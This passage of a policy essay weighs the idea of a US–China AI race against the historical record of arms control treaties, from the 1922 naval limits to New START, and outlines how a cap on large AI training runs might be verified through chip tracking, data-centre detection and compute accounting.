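All these models assume a contest with a prize for the winner. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, disputed the military version of this assumption in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He argued that military spending on AI was too modest to fit the usual definition of an arms race, and that AI is more like electricity than a weapon. He still worried that fear of falling behind would push armed forces to deploy systems before they were safe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" and argues that American talk of a contest for superintelligence goes beyond the evidence that Beijing has joined one.

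The law professors Arbel and Tokson add that a leader's success helps its competitors. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it said little about its methods, but the release showed that letting a model reason for longer worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that make advanced chips, last for decades. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skills, which are much harder to copy than ideas about AI.

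Arbel and Tokson also doubt that self-improving AI would give a country a lasting lead, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power. This is the least secure part of their argument, since nobody knows how much AI will speed up AI research.

Nuclear weapons give a separate reason to doubt that anyone could win outright. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The defender could use decoys and disconnect its systems from networks, and the attacker could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. If Fearon is right, racing alone is worth less than it seems. Lowering the lone racer's payoff in the table from 10 to 7 reduces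 the risk at which mutual restraint becomes stable from 13% to just under 4%.

But governments act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that fear alone of a disarming attack could lead a state to strike first. Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might reduce such fears by shortening the period in which neither side knows what the other has. Brundage replies that speed is itself the danger because competitors are already cutting corners. Kreps's remedy also depends on openness, which governments in a race have good reason to avoid.

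Believing that a rival is racing can also start a race. In the payoff table with a 20% risk, a Chinese government that is 70% confident of American restraint should hold back. If speeches in Washington about winning reduce its confidence to 50%, it should race. American officials would then see the race they had been warning about, and their own confidence in Chinese restraint would fall. This is a reason to look for evidence that a rival is racing before assuming it, although denying that there is a race does not solve the problem, since the rival may be racing anyway.

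The United States once built up its forces in response to a Soviet lead that did not exist. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that by 1961, when the US government discovered its mistake, the United States had 40 of these missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

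## What happened when rivals limited their weapons

The missile gap ended when American satellites could count Soviet launch sites. Eleven years later, Washington and Moscow relied on satellites to check a treaty limiting such missiles. Dodge and Hochberg nevertheless read the history of arms control as a warning that dictatorships cheat and democracies that comply end up weaker. Fujimoto and Benz draw the opposite lesson, that agreements between adversaries have made catastrophe less likely. One can test both readings by asking, in each case, what the agreement limited, how the parties checked it, who cheated, and what the side that complied lost.

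### How rare agreements are

In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. That is fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Even this count is generous, because it includes demilitarised zones, terms that winners imposed on losers, and agreements between states that got along fairly well.

Agreements with serious checking are much rarer. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds more than a dozen nuclear agreements that require verification. It finds only two major ones for all other weapons since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-defunct treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

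Rivals rarely limit their weapons, even though arming is expensive and often leaves them no safer. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, studied three rivalries: the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and the United States and Iraq after 1990. These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and the rivals left most of it unlimited. Coe and Vaynman mainly blame the difficulty of inspecting a rival without learning its secrets.

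The numbers support pessimism about reaching an agreement, but they are weaker evidence on whether agreements work once states have signed them. The record of signed agreements may even make them look more effective than they are, since states tend to sign where they expect to be able to catch cheats.

### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building bigger battleships at great expense. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap thirty American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), half of them still under construction. The 1922 treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five navies largely stopped building capital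 ships for ten years. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the pause to 1936 and limited smaller warships.

The treaties provided for no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and journalists could see it. According to documents that Coe and Vaynman quote, the British Admiralty believed a "large excess would be readily detected", though a small one might not be. The Admiralty was right about both. Nobody secretly built an extra battle fleet, but Japan understated the weight of its Mogami-class cruisers by more than 2,000 tons, declaring them at 8,500.

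Germany also lied about the size of its ships, a leading example in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026). The battleship Bismarck displaced 41,700 tons, 19% more than Germany had announced, and the cruiser Admiral Hipper was about 45% over. British officials had political reasons not to notice. One official who vouched for Germany's good faith had helped negotiate the naval agreement with it. The Admiralty began to accept the truth only after the Royal Navy sank the Bismarck and questioned the survivors.

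Dodge is persuasive about the British officials, but describes some German violations as cheating on the Washington treaty, which Germany never signed. Germany's ships broke the terms the Allies had imposed at Versailles, and then a separate agreement Britain made with Hitler in 1935. The Versailles case also offers some evidence for inspection. Allied inspectors stayed in Germany until early 1927. The Germans hid things from them, but Coe and Vaynman found that the British thought the supervision worked and worried about what would happen without it. Germany rearmed on a large scale only after the inspectors had left.

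The cheating did rather little harm to the navies that complied. Germany completed only two battleships of the Bismarck's class, while Britain had fifteen capital ships when war broke out. A legal concession to Japan may have done more harm. To get Japan to accept a smaller fleet, the United States had promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, and Japan captured Guam within days of attacking Pearl Harbor in December 1941. But much of the United States' weakness was its own choice. The promise had lapsed five years before the attack, Congress refused in 1939 to fund improvements to Guam's harbour, and until 1934 the country had built fewer warships than the treaties allowed.

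Japan ended the arrangement openly, giving the required two years' notice in December 1934. Congress had voted that year to build up to the treaty limits, and in 1940 it voted to enlarge the navy by about 70%. The treaties had held back competition in the largest ships for fourteen years, and when they ended, the United States had a warning and the shipyards to respond. The treaties did not prevent a war, because Japan's aims in Asia had not changed.

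### The test moratorium and the 1963 ban

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. They signed nothing and allowed no inspections. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would not test unless the West did.

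On 1 September 1961, with almost no warning, the Soviet Union began a series of more than fifty nuclear tests. One of them, at about 50 megatons, was the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. No treaty existed, so the tests were not strictly a violation, but Moscow had plainly been preparing them in secret while it negotiated. Other countries could easily detect the explosions but had not detected the preparations.

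The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not start a full series of atmospheric tests until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet series began. President Kennedy complained that American laboratories could not keep their best scientists preparing for experiments that might never happen, and he resolved "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

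This is good evidence against an informal pause. The Soviet Union kept its teams ready while the United States let its readiness decline, and the Soviet Union gained months. A pause in AI training could go the same way if American researchers left for other jobs while a Chinese laboratory kept its staff together. The delay did not change the nuclear balance, because the United States had roughly 22,000 warheads in 1961 and the Soviet Union about 2,500. A country with a narrow lead could not have dismissed such a delay so easily.

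The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in August 1963 to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Washington wanted seven a year on Soviet territory to investigate suspicious tremors, and Moscow offered three at most. Atmospheric tests did not require inspections because aircraft could collect their radioactive debris far outside the country responsible.

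None of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. Some underground tests on both sides breached the treaty by leaking debris across borders, but these breaches were minor and mostly accidental. Complying was easy because both superpowers went on to conduct hundreds of tests underground. Kennedy also won over sceptical generals with four safeguards: an active programme of underground testing, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere, and better detection. These addressed what had gone wrong in 1961.

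The ban cut radioactive fallout sharply but hardly slowed the arms race, because the parties kept their bombs and gave up only one way of testing them.

### Missiles and missile defences, 1972

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). One froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The United States kept 1,054 on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Washington accepted the smaller number because it was ahead in bombers and in warheads per missile, which the freeze did not limit. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, let each country defend only two sites against incoming missiles. They later reduced this to one.

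Under SALT, the superpowers used satellites to check each other's compliance, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them. Coe and Vaynman compare SALT with a similar freeze that the two sides discussed in 1964 but never agreed on. They argue that the later talks succeeded because satellite photography had improved so much in between.

The Soviet Union fell behind schedule in dismantling some old launchers, admitted it and caught up. Its more serious violation was a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, so that they could not guide a defence of its interior. American satellites spotted the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983. Moscow insisted that it was for tracking spacecraft and admitted the violation only in 1989, after Washington had refused to conclude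 a new treaty on long-range weapons until the radar came down. The United States detected the violation quickly but took six years to get the Soviet Union to comply, which fits Dodge's complaint that democracies struggle to respond to cheating. However, one radar without a network of interceptors gave the Soviet Union little protection.

Dodge also blames the 1972 agreements for the growth of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, saying Moscow took advantage of American restraint to enlarge it dramatically. The arsenal did grow, but the agreements did not limit warheads. The United States began putting several warheads on individual missiles in 1970, some years before the Soviet Union did, and by the late 1980s each side had around 10,000 or more warheads on its long-range forces. The lesson is that states shift their competition to whatever a treaty doesn't limit.

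Nor did the ABM Treaty prohibit American research on missile defence, as Dodge says. John Maurer, a historian of arms control, shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that American negotiators deliberately kept the right to do research and to test some systems. The United States closed its one permitted site, in North Dakota, in 1976, within months of completing it, so it had given up very little that it wanted at the time. When it later wanted a national missile defence, it gave notice and left the treaty in 2002.

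### Using limits to compete

Maurer (2018), in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, argues that American leaders never saw arms control as purely cooperative. They tried to limit the weapons in which the Soviet Union was strong and avoid limits on those in which the United States was strong.

Early proposals too obviously favored the state making them. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have let the United States keep its nuclear weapons for the time being, in exchange for a promise to disarm later, while no other country could build any. The Soviet Union refused. Maurer points out that it agreed to the 1963 test ban only after it had caught up in atmospheric testing.

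The ABM Treaty shows how the method worked once the two sides were closer. In March 1969 Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed a missile defence with twelve sites. He was confident that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. But the first phase passed the Senate that August only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a 50–50 tie. Laird concluded that Congress would not pay for the rest, while the Soviet Union could build as many sites as it liked.

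So Laird began to support a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to what Congress was willing to fund for the United States. The State Department also wanted a strict limit, but because it thought missile defences made war more likely. When Congress later seemed more willing to spend, the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers. In 1969 Kissinger had described the aim of the talks as preserving "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Maurer (2022), in *Competitive arms control*, concludes from newly opened archives that steering the competition towards American strengths was a central purpose of the negotiations.

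Later treaties followed the same pattern. The Soviet Union relied on large land-based missiles, so the 1991 START treaty made it dismantle half of its heaviest ones and cut the total weight its missiles could carry by nearly 50%. The same rules required no such cuts from the United States, which had no missiles in the heavy class.

Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* summarises work by Tobias Risse, who argues that major powers shape negotiations so that the limits fall mainly on their rivals. Smaller states whose rival is a major power therefore support arms control less. A major power facing another major power has more to lose from a limit but also more to gain, and Risse finds that the rivalry has little overall effect on its support. This finding seems inconsistent with the idea that rivalry itself rules out agreements.

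Maurer recommends the competitive approach for AI, in which a state can accept a limit and still try to win. The United States might, for instance, seek a limit on mass-produced autonomous drones, which China's factories are well placed to make. But NPEC's *Making Arms Control Competitive Again* includes among the approach's basic rules that the United States should not limit a technology in which it has a decisive advantage. By that rule, Washington should refuse a cap on training frontier models as long as it is far ahead. Beijing has reacted to Amodei's proposals much as Moscow reacted to the Baruch Plan.

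### The biological weapons that the Soviet Union kept

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did. Over the next few years it destroyed its stocks and converted its programme to defensive work, such as vaccines. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons were slow, unpredictable and unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The speechwriter William Safire remembered Nixon saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The advisers also did not want to advertise a cheap way for poorer states to kill on a scale similar to that of nuclear weapons.

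The unilateral rule soon became a mutual limit. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections or say how much of a dangerous germ a state may keep for peaceful research. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Washington accepted these terms partly because it had already given up its own biological weapons, so a treaty that put any pressure on others looked like a gain.

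The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. In the early 1970s it set up an organisation called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists bred plague and anthrax that resisted antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that the military stored tonnes of smallpox virus. The Soviet government designed one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, to produce about 300 tonnes of anthrax in less than a year if war came.

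In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The outbreak gave outsiders a strong clue that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible. Satellite images could not settle the question, because a building full of fermenters looks the same from above whether it makes vaccines or weapons.

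Good evidence came when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention took effect. Alibek went to the United States in 1992, the year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme.

American and British leaders responded weakly, raising the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they did not want to endanger other negotiations. In 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included the main military sites. Since 2021 the State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive programme. The United States has not consistently supported inspections either. In 2001 it rejected a draft inspection system for the convention, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose American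 trade secrets and defensive research.

Biological weapons are the strongest case for the handicap claim. The United States gave them up unilaterally, and the Soviet Union signed a treaty promising to do the same while building the largest biological weapons programme in history. For years, intelligence agencies could not establish what was happening, even with spies and satellites, and nobody punished the violation when it came to light. The technology was also dual-use, easy to hide and mostly in nominally civilian hands. AI software has all three features, though the data centres used to train large models are much harder to hide than a fermenter.

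### Whether giving them up weakened the United States

Even with a violation on this scale, whether disarming left the United States worse off depends on what American germ weapons would have added.

American biological weapons would not have protected anyone from the diseases spread by Soviet ones. Their only use against the Soviet programme would have been to threaten retaliation, which the United States could already do with thousands of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union also gained no bargaining power from its arsenal in peacetime, because it could not threaten people with weapons it denied having.

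One serious objection is that biological weapons were useful, although Nixon's advisers thought otherwise. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had shown that aircraft could spread disease agents across very large areas. In a war, the Soviet Union would have had an option that the United States lacked, and an American president might have hesitated to answer an epidemic of uncertain origin with nuclear missiles. But keeping the weapons would have solved only part of this problem, because retaliating with them would also have required knowing whom to blame.

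Dodge and Hochberg raise the better objection, that a state which complies with a ban learns less about the banned weapon than one that cheats. Soviet scientists learned how to make germs survive drying, storage and antibiotics, and American doctors did not know what they might have to treat. The convention allows defensive research, so the United States could have done far more of it, but a government that believes a danger has gone is unlikely to spend much on protection. In the 1991 Gulf War against Iraq, which had a biological weapons programme, American forces had enough anthrax vaccine for only about 150,000 of the more than half a million troops they sent.

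Without inspections, the treaty also gave Soviet leaders no way to confirm American compliance, which made it easier to justify their own programme to the people who worked in it. Alibek said his superiors had told him that the United States was secretly continuing its programme, and that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991. Soviet leaders might have cheated even if they had been able to inspect those sites earlier.

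On balance, renouncing biological weapons did the United States little military harm, largely because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Neglecting its defences afterwards did more harm. A state that gave up advanced AI while its rival cheated would have no such fallback if AI proved decisive and nothing else could offset it. A limit on one dangerous use of AI, such as designing pathogens, would be closer to Nixon's decision than a limit on AI as a whole.

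### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any capital in western Europe. NATO responded by preparing to deploy new American missiles there while offering to negotiate. This led to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

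Satellites could not keep track of missiles on trucks, so the treaty relied on inspectors more heavily than either side had accepted before. Inspectors counted the stocks, watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. Each country also kept a permanent team outside a factory in the other country. The Soviet factory still made the SS-25, a permitted missile that looked like the banned SS-20 from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two apart without opening anything, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

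Vaynman thinks doubt about the other side's intentions helped produce this treaty. When a government is sure that its rival will cheat, it does not bother to negotiate. By 1987 American officials could no longer be sure the Soviets would cheat, because Gorbachev was changing Soviet politics, and intrusive inspections let them risk an agreement. In September of that year they were still arguing about how much verification to demand.

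The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Russia later developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, and had begun testing it by about 2008. The United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014, and Russian units had the missile by 2017. Russia denied the violation and accused the United States of breaches of its own. As in Germany after 1927, the serious violation came after the inspectors had left, but their departure doesn't fully explain it, since Russia's relations with the West had also collapsed.

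The United States responded by complaining for years while it kept to the treaty, then left in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a land-based cruise missile of the formerly banned range. It could do this so soon because the treaty had never covered missiles on ships and aircraft, and the United States had kept improving those.

The treaty's eventual disadvantage to the United States had more to do with China, which had never joined and had built up a large force of land-based missiles. *It's Time to Make a New Deal* (2018) argues that the ban left the United States with expensive ways of deterring China, most of which put thousands of Americans within range of Chinese missiles. This would have mattered less in 1987, when the American economy was eighteen times the size of China's, than in 2018, when it was only one and a half times as large. A treaty that suits two rivals can handicap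 both when a third becomes powerful. An American-Chinese limit on AI would run the same risk if companies elsewhere caught up.

### From START to no treaty at all

START, which the superpowers signed in July 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Both sides completed the reductions by the end of 2001. A second START treaty, signed in 1993, never took effect. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 called for further cuts but had no inspections of its own. New START, which took effect in February 2011, lowered the limits to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

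New START allowed each country eighteen inspections a year. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a country has but not how many warheads are inside a missile, so inspectors chose a missile and the hosts uncovered enough of it for them to count the warheads. The two countries carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged data twice a year.

Verification broke down while the limits were still in force. Both sides suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. The State Department later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit at times in 2024, though not by enough to upset the nuclear balance. The United States had thousands of warheads in storage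 and could load some of them back onto its missiles and submarines.

New START expired in February 2026, leaving American and Russian long-range forces without treaty limits for the first time since START took effect in 1994. Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Dodge describes the offer as a trap, arguing that the United States would have obeyed the limits and Russia would not have. Trump has expressed interest in new negotiations, but in August Dodge still treated a successor treaty as an open question. China, which has never accepted such limits on its own forces, had built up to roughly 600 warheads by 2025.

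### Testing the pessimistic reading

Dodge and Hochberg are right that the Soviet Union and Russia often cheated, and that Washington often took years to react. The Soviet biological weapons programme, the Krasnoyarsk radar and Russia's 9M729 missile were all real violations, and the biological programme was worse than most defenders of arms control acknowledge.

Their reading does not hold as a general rule, because Moscow kept to some limits. It did not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after 1963, and it dismantled thousands of missiles under the INF and START treaties while American inspectors watched. It usually cheated when it could probably hide the violation or had little reason to fear the response. That pattern is a reason to choose limits carefully, whereas Dodge thinks the United States is probably safer with no treaties at all.

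The United States has not always obeyed the "spirit" of its agreements, though Dodge also says it does. It put more warheads on its missiles as soon as a treaty capped launchers, interpreted the ABM Treaty loosely in the 1980s to accommodate Reagan's missile defence plans, and left both that treaty and the INF Treaty when they became inconvenient. Leaving openly is far better than cheating, but the limits did not trap the United States once its interests changed.

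Nuclear testing is the example in Dodge's paper that bears most directly on unilateral rules. The United States stopped testing in 1992 and has kept to a comprehensive ban even though the Senate rejected it in 1999. Dodge argues that American weapons laboratories have lost skills as a result, and that Russia and China can now produce new warheads more easily. But neither country is known to have carried out a full-scale test since the 1990s, and the United States had already conducted more than a thousand tests, compared with about 45 by China. A halt that everyone more or less observes preserves the advantage of the country with the most data. The loss of production capacity is a better complaint, but much of that loss came from closing factories after the Cold War, which no test ban required.

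### Testing the optimistic reading

Fujimoto and Benz say that arms control has "demonstrably decreased" the likelihood and potential severity of conflict. The claim about severity is reasonable, because the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has around 12,000 now. The claim about likelihood is much harder to support, because the nuclear powers also avoided nuclear war before 1963, when they had no treaties. Maurer, who surveyed the research, calls the record ambiguous for every theory of how arms control prevents war.

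Within ten months of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a test ban and a hotline between Washington and Moscow. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the crisis and suggests that extreme dangers can produce deep and fairly quick cooperation. But the crisis also convinced Soviet leaders that they must never again negotiate from weakness, and they built more than a thousand long-range missiles over the next decade. An AI disaster could likewise lead to a useful but narrow agreement and a faster race.

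In 2019, Brookings' *Jettisoning arms control endangers America's edge in great power politics* warned that Washington was dismantling restrictions that had held back potential challengers. This was partly true of Russia but not of China, whose missiles the INF Treaty did not cover.

The timing of the agreements suggests that Gray's paradox holds for deep reductions but not for modest limits. Keith Payne, in his foreword to Dodge's paper, recalls Gray's quip: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Enemies have made deep reductions only when they were becoming less hostile. Edelman (2021), in *Arms Control*, notes that many specialists regard 1988 to 1998 as the golden era of arms control, and by then the Cold War was ending or over. But enemies have also agreed, while still hostile, to modest limits that each could check and live with. Nixon signed the 1972 agreements within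 weeks of mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and the test ban came in one of the most dangerous periods of the rivalry.

### What the limits that held had in common

The table compares the cases by whether rivals could see a serious violation and by how much the limited weapon or activity was worth to them.

| Limit | Could rivals see a serious violation? | What was the restricted option worth? | Outcome |
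|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes, during years of construction | A great deal, especially to Japan by the 1930s | Lasted until Japan withdrew, with notice, at the end of 1936 |
| Test moratorium, 1958 | Tests, but not preparations | A great deal to both | Soviet Union resumed after nearly three years |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes, from debris | Little, with underground tests still legal | Still holds |
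| Missile defences, 1972 | Yes, by satellite | Little at first, more to the United States later | Lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | No | Little to the United States, much to the Soviet Union | Soviet Union violated it from the start |
| INF missiles, 1987 | Yes, while inspections lasted | Little at first, more to Russia and the United States later | Russian violation, then American withdrawal in 2019 |
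| Deployed warheads, 2011 | Yes, until inspections stopped | Moderate, with thousands in reserve | Expired in 2026 |

Being able to detect violations seems necessary for a limit to hold, but it was never enough on its own. The one ban with no reliable means of checking failed completely. The moratorium also failed, even though everyone could see the tests, and the Soviet Union gained from resuming them and lost only goodwill.

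Limits worked better when both sides thought the weapon had little military value. In 1972 the United States wrongly assumed that Soviet generals shared its poor opinion of germ weapons, an error Dodge calls mirror-imaging. A weapon's value can also change. Missile defences and intermediate-range missiles both became more attractive to countries that had once been content to give them up, and AI changes much faster than either.

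The ability to respond is the condition a government can do the most to improve on its own. American shipyards in the 1930s, Kennedy's safeguards in 1963 and the warheads in storage under New START all reduced what a rival could gain by breaking out of an agreement. In AI, a government could keep research teams together and data centres running on permitted work during a pause, so that training could restart within weeks. This would cost money and make the pause less complete. It would also make each side a little more nervous about the other, since a government that intended to cheat could make the same preparations.

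Rough balance is the condition AI meets least well. The Soviet Union rejected freezes while it was behind and accepted limits once it had nearly caught up. Japan accepted a permanently smaller fleet in 1922, but only because it received something else it wanted, and it grew to resent the ratio. China is behind in both models and computing power, so a simple freeze would require it to accept the kind of terms Moscow refused. A bargain more like the 1922 one would have to give China something valuable in return, as Hughes did with the Pacific bases.

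## Whether limits on AI could be checked

Even an agreement that suited both Washington and Beijing would need a way to detect cheating, and each government would probably have to let the other's inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely limit their weapons because it is hard to let inspectors see enough to detect a violation without also helping the inspectors' side win a war or an arms race.

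### What inspectors must see and what states must hide

Coe and Vaynman express the first requirement in a model in which one state promises not to arm and another watches it. If present and future gains count equally, the promise is credible when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A secret weapons effort costs k and succeeds within a given period with probability λ. Success leaves the cheat better off by G than if the other side had caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. The cheat loses the benefits of the deal, worth at most S, if the effort succeeds and becomes visible. It also loses them if the other side notices the effort before it succeeds, which happens with probability τ.

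Suppose k is 2, λ is 10% and G is 100. If the deal is worth 20 to the state that might cheat, the other side needs a one-in-three chance of noticing the effort in each period. If the deal is worth only 10, the required chance rises to 78%. When monitoring is good enough, neither side has to trust the other, because even a state willing to cheat does better by complying.

Iraq illustrates the second requirement. Before the 2003 war, it obstructed international inspections even though it no longer had the weapons programmes inspectors were looking for. To confirm this, the inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. The CIA had also penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials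 took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how small its stocks of war material were. France might then have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

An AI agreement would raise similar problems. Inspectors might need to check model weights and training code, which are also what a rival would most like to steal. Counting chips is less sensitive, but in China it would reveal smuggled Nvidia processors, and Washington could use their serial numbers to trace the dealers who supplied them. Beijing might refuse inspections for that reason alone, and American officials might then conclude that it was hiding a training run. An amnesty for chips that each side declared at the start would reduce that risk.

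The superpowers overcame this obstacle in their treaty on intermediate-range missiles by giving inspectors much narrower access than Washington first proposed. The original proposal allowed inspections of any missile site at any time, but Washington then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. Coe and Vaynman expect three things to make such compromises easier: a monitor that both sides trust to report only whether a state has complied, better sensors that work from outside, and open societies. Openness would help Beijing more than Washington, because American companies announce their data centres and apply for public building permits.

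### Technology with too many uses

Some dual-use technologies have been much easier to limit than others. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy depend on the technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, but if the technology is widely used, that access reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

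| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military uses easy to recognise** | Mature long-range missiles: states had several workable ways to check | Warships and aircraft: states relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections |
| **Military uses hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons and modern satellites: states failed to agree on limits |

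Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside of a computer whether its software routes delivery vans or bombers, and a government that let them read the software might reveal much else. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities, for instance by agreeing not to carry out certain kinds of attack. Other states could then see a violation's effects without inspecting any software, but they could respond only after the damage was done.

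Their pessimism is persuasive about limits on military uses of AI. It applies less well to a cap on large training runs, because a cap on both military and civilian runs would not require inspectors to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman similarly mention that, between the world wars, the great powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, which would have been easy to check but might have harmed their economies too much. A training cap would do far less economic harm, since people could keep using existing models.

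Even with the cap, secrecy remains a problem because the same data centres may hold commercial and military secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore recommend keeping AI data centres separate from other computing and from sensitive military sites.

### Checking a cap on training, step by step

Scher and Thiergart's report and the 2025 report by Baker and colleagues are two of the most detailed accounts of how to check such a cap. Both assume that a determined government is trying to cheat. Scher and Thiergart imagine a government with physical access to the chips and billions of dollars to spend on evading the checks. Baker and colleagues consider a state whose chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and AI laboratories all help it cheat.

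Scher and Thiergart also assume strong political support for an agreement, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. Their estimates therefore show only what engineers could do if governments wanted an agreement.

Inspectors would start by counting chips as they leave the factory. Fewer than twenty plants make the most advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces nearly all the processors, three companies make the fast memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors would record each chip's identity, track the chip to a data centre, and later check a random sample there. They would need the same access to the Chinese factories that supply Huawei.

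The next step would be to find the chips that already exist. Each country would declare its AI data centres, and inspectors would visit them to count the chips. Satellites and national intelligence agencies could then look for undeclared sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than ten megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, mainly by their cooling equipment. Satellites may miss smaller sites.

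Operators would then declare what their chips had been doing, and inspectors would check that the declared work accounted for nearly all the available computing time. Suppose the cap is 10^26 operations, the Illinois threshold, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of that size takes about 70 million chip-hours, or roughly a month on 100,000 chips. If inspectors can account for 90% of the time on those chips, a secret run in the remaining 10% would take almost ten months. If they can account for 99%, it would take eight years. Scher and Thiergart suggest making a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long as it otherwise would, which is roughly the 99% case.

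Inspectors could test whether a declaration is true by repeating part of the work. The operator would save copies of a model at intervals during training. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, redo the calculations on other computers, and check that the results approximately match. If 5% of the declared intervals were false and every false one failed the test, checking 60 intervals would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false interval. But an operator might be able to fake a result that passes, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for this among the unsolved problems.

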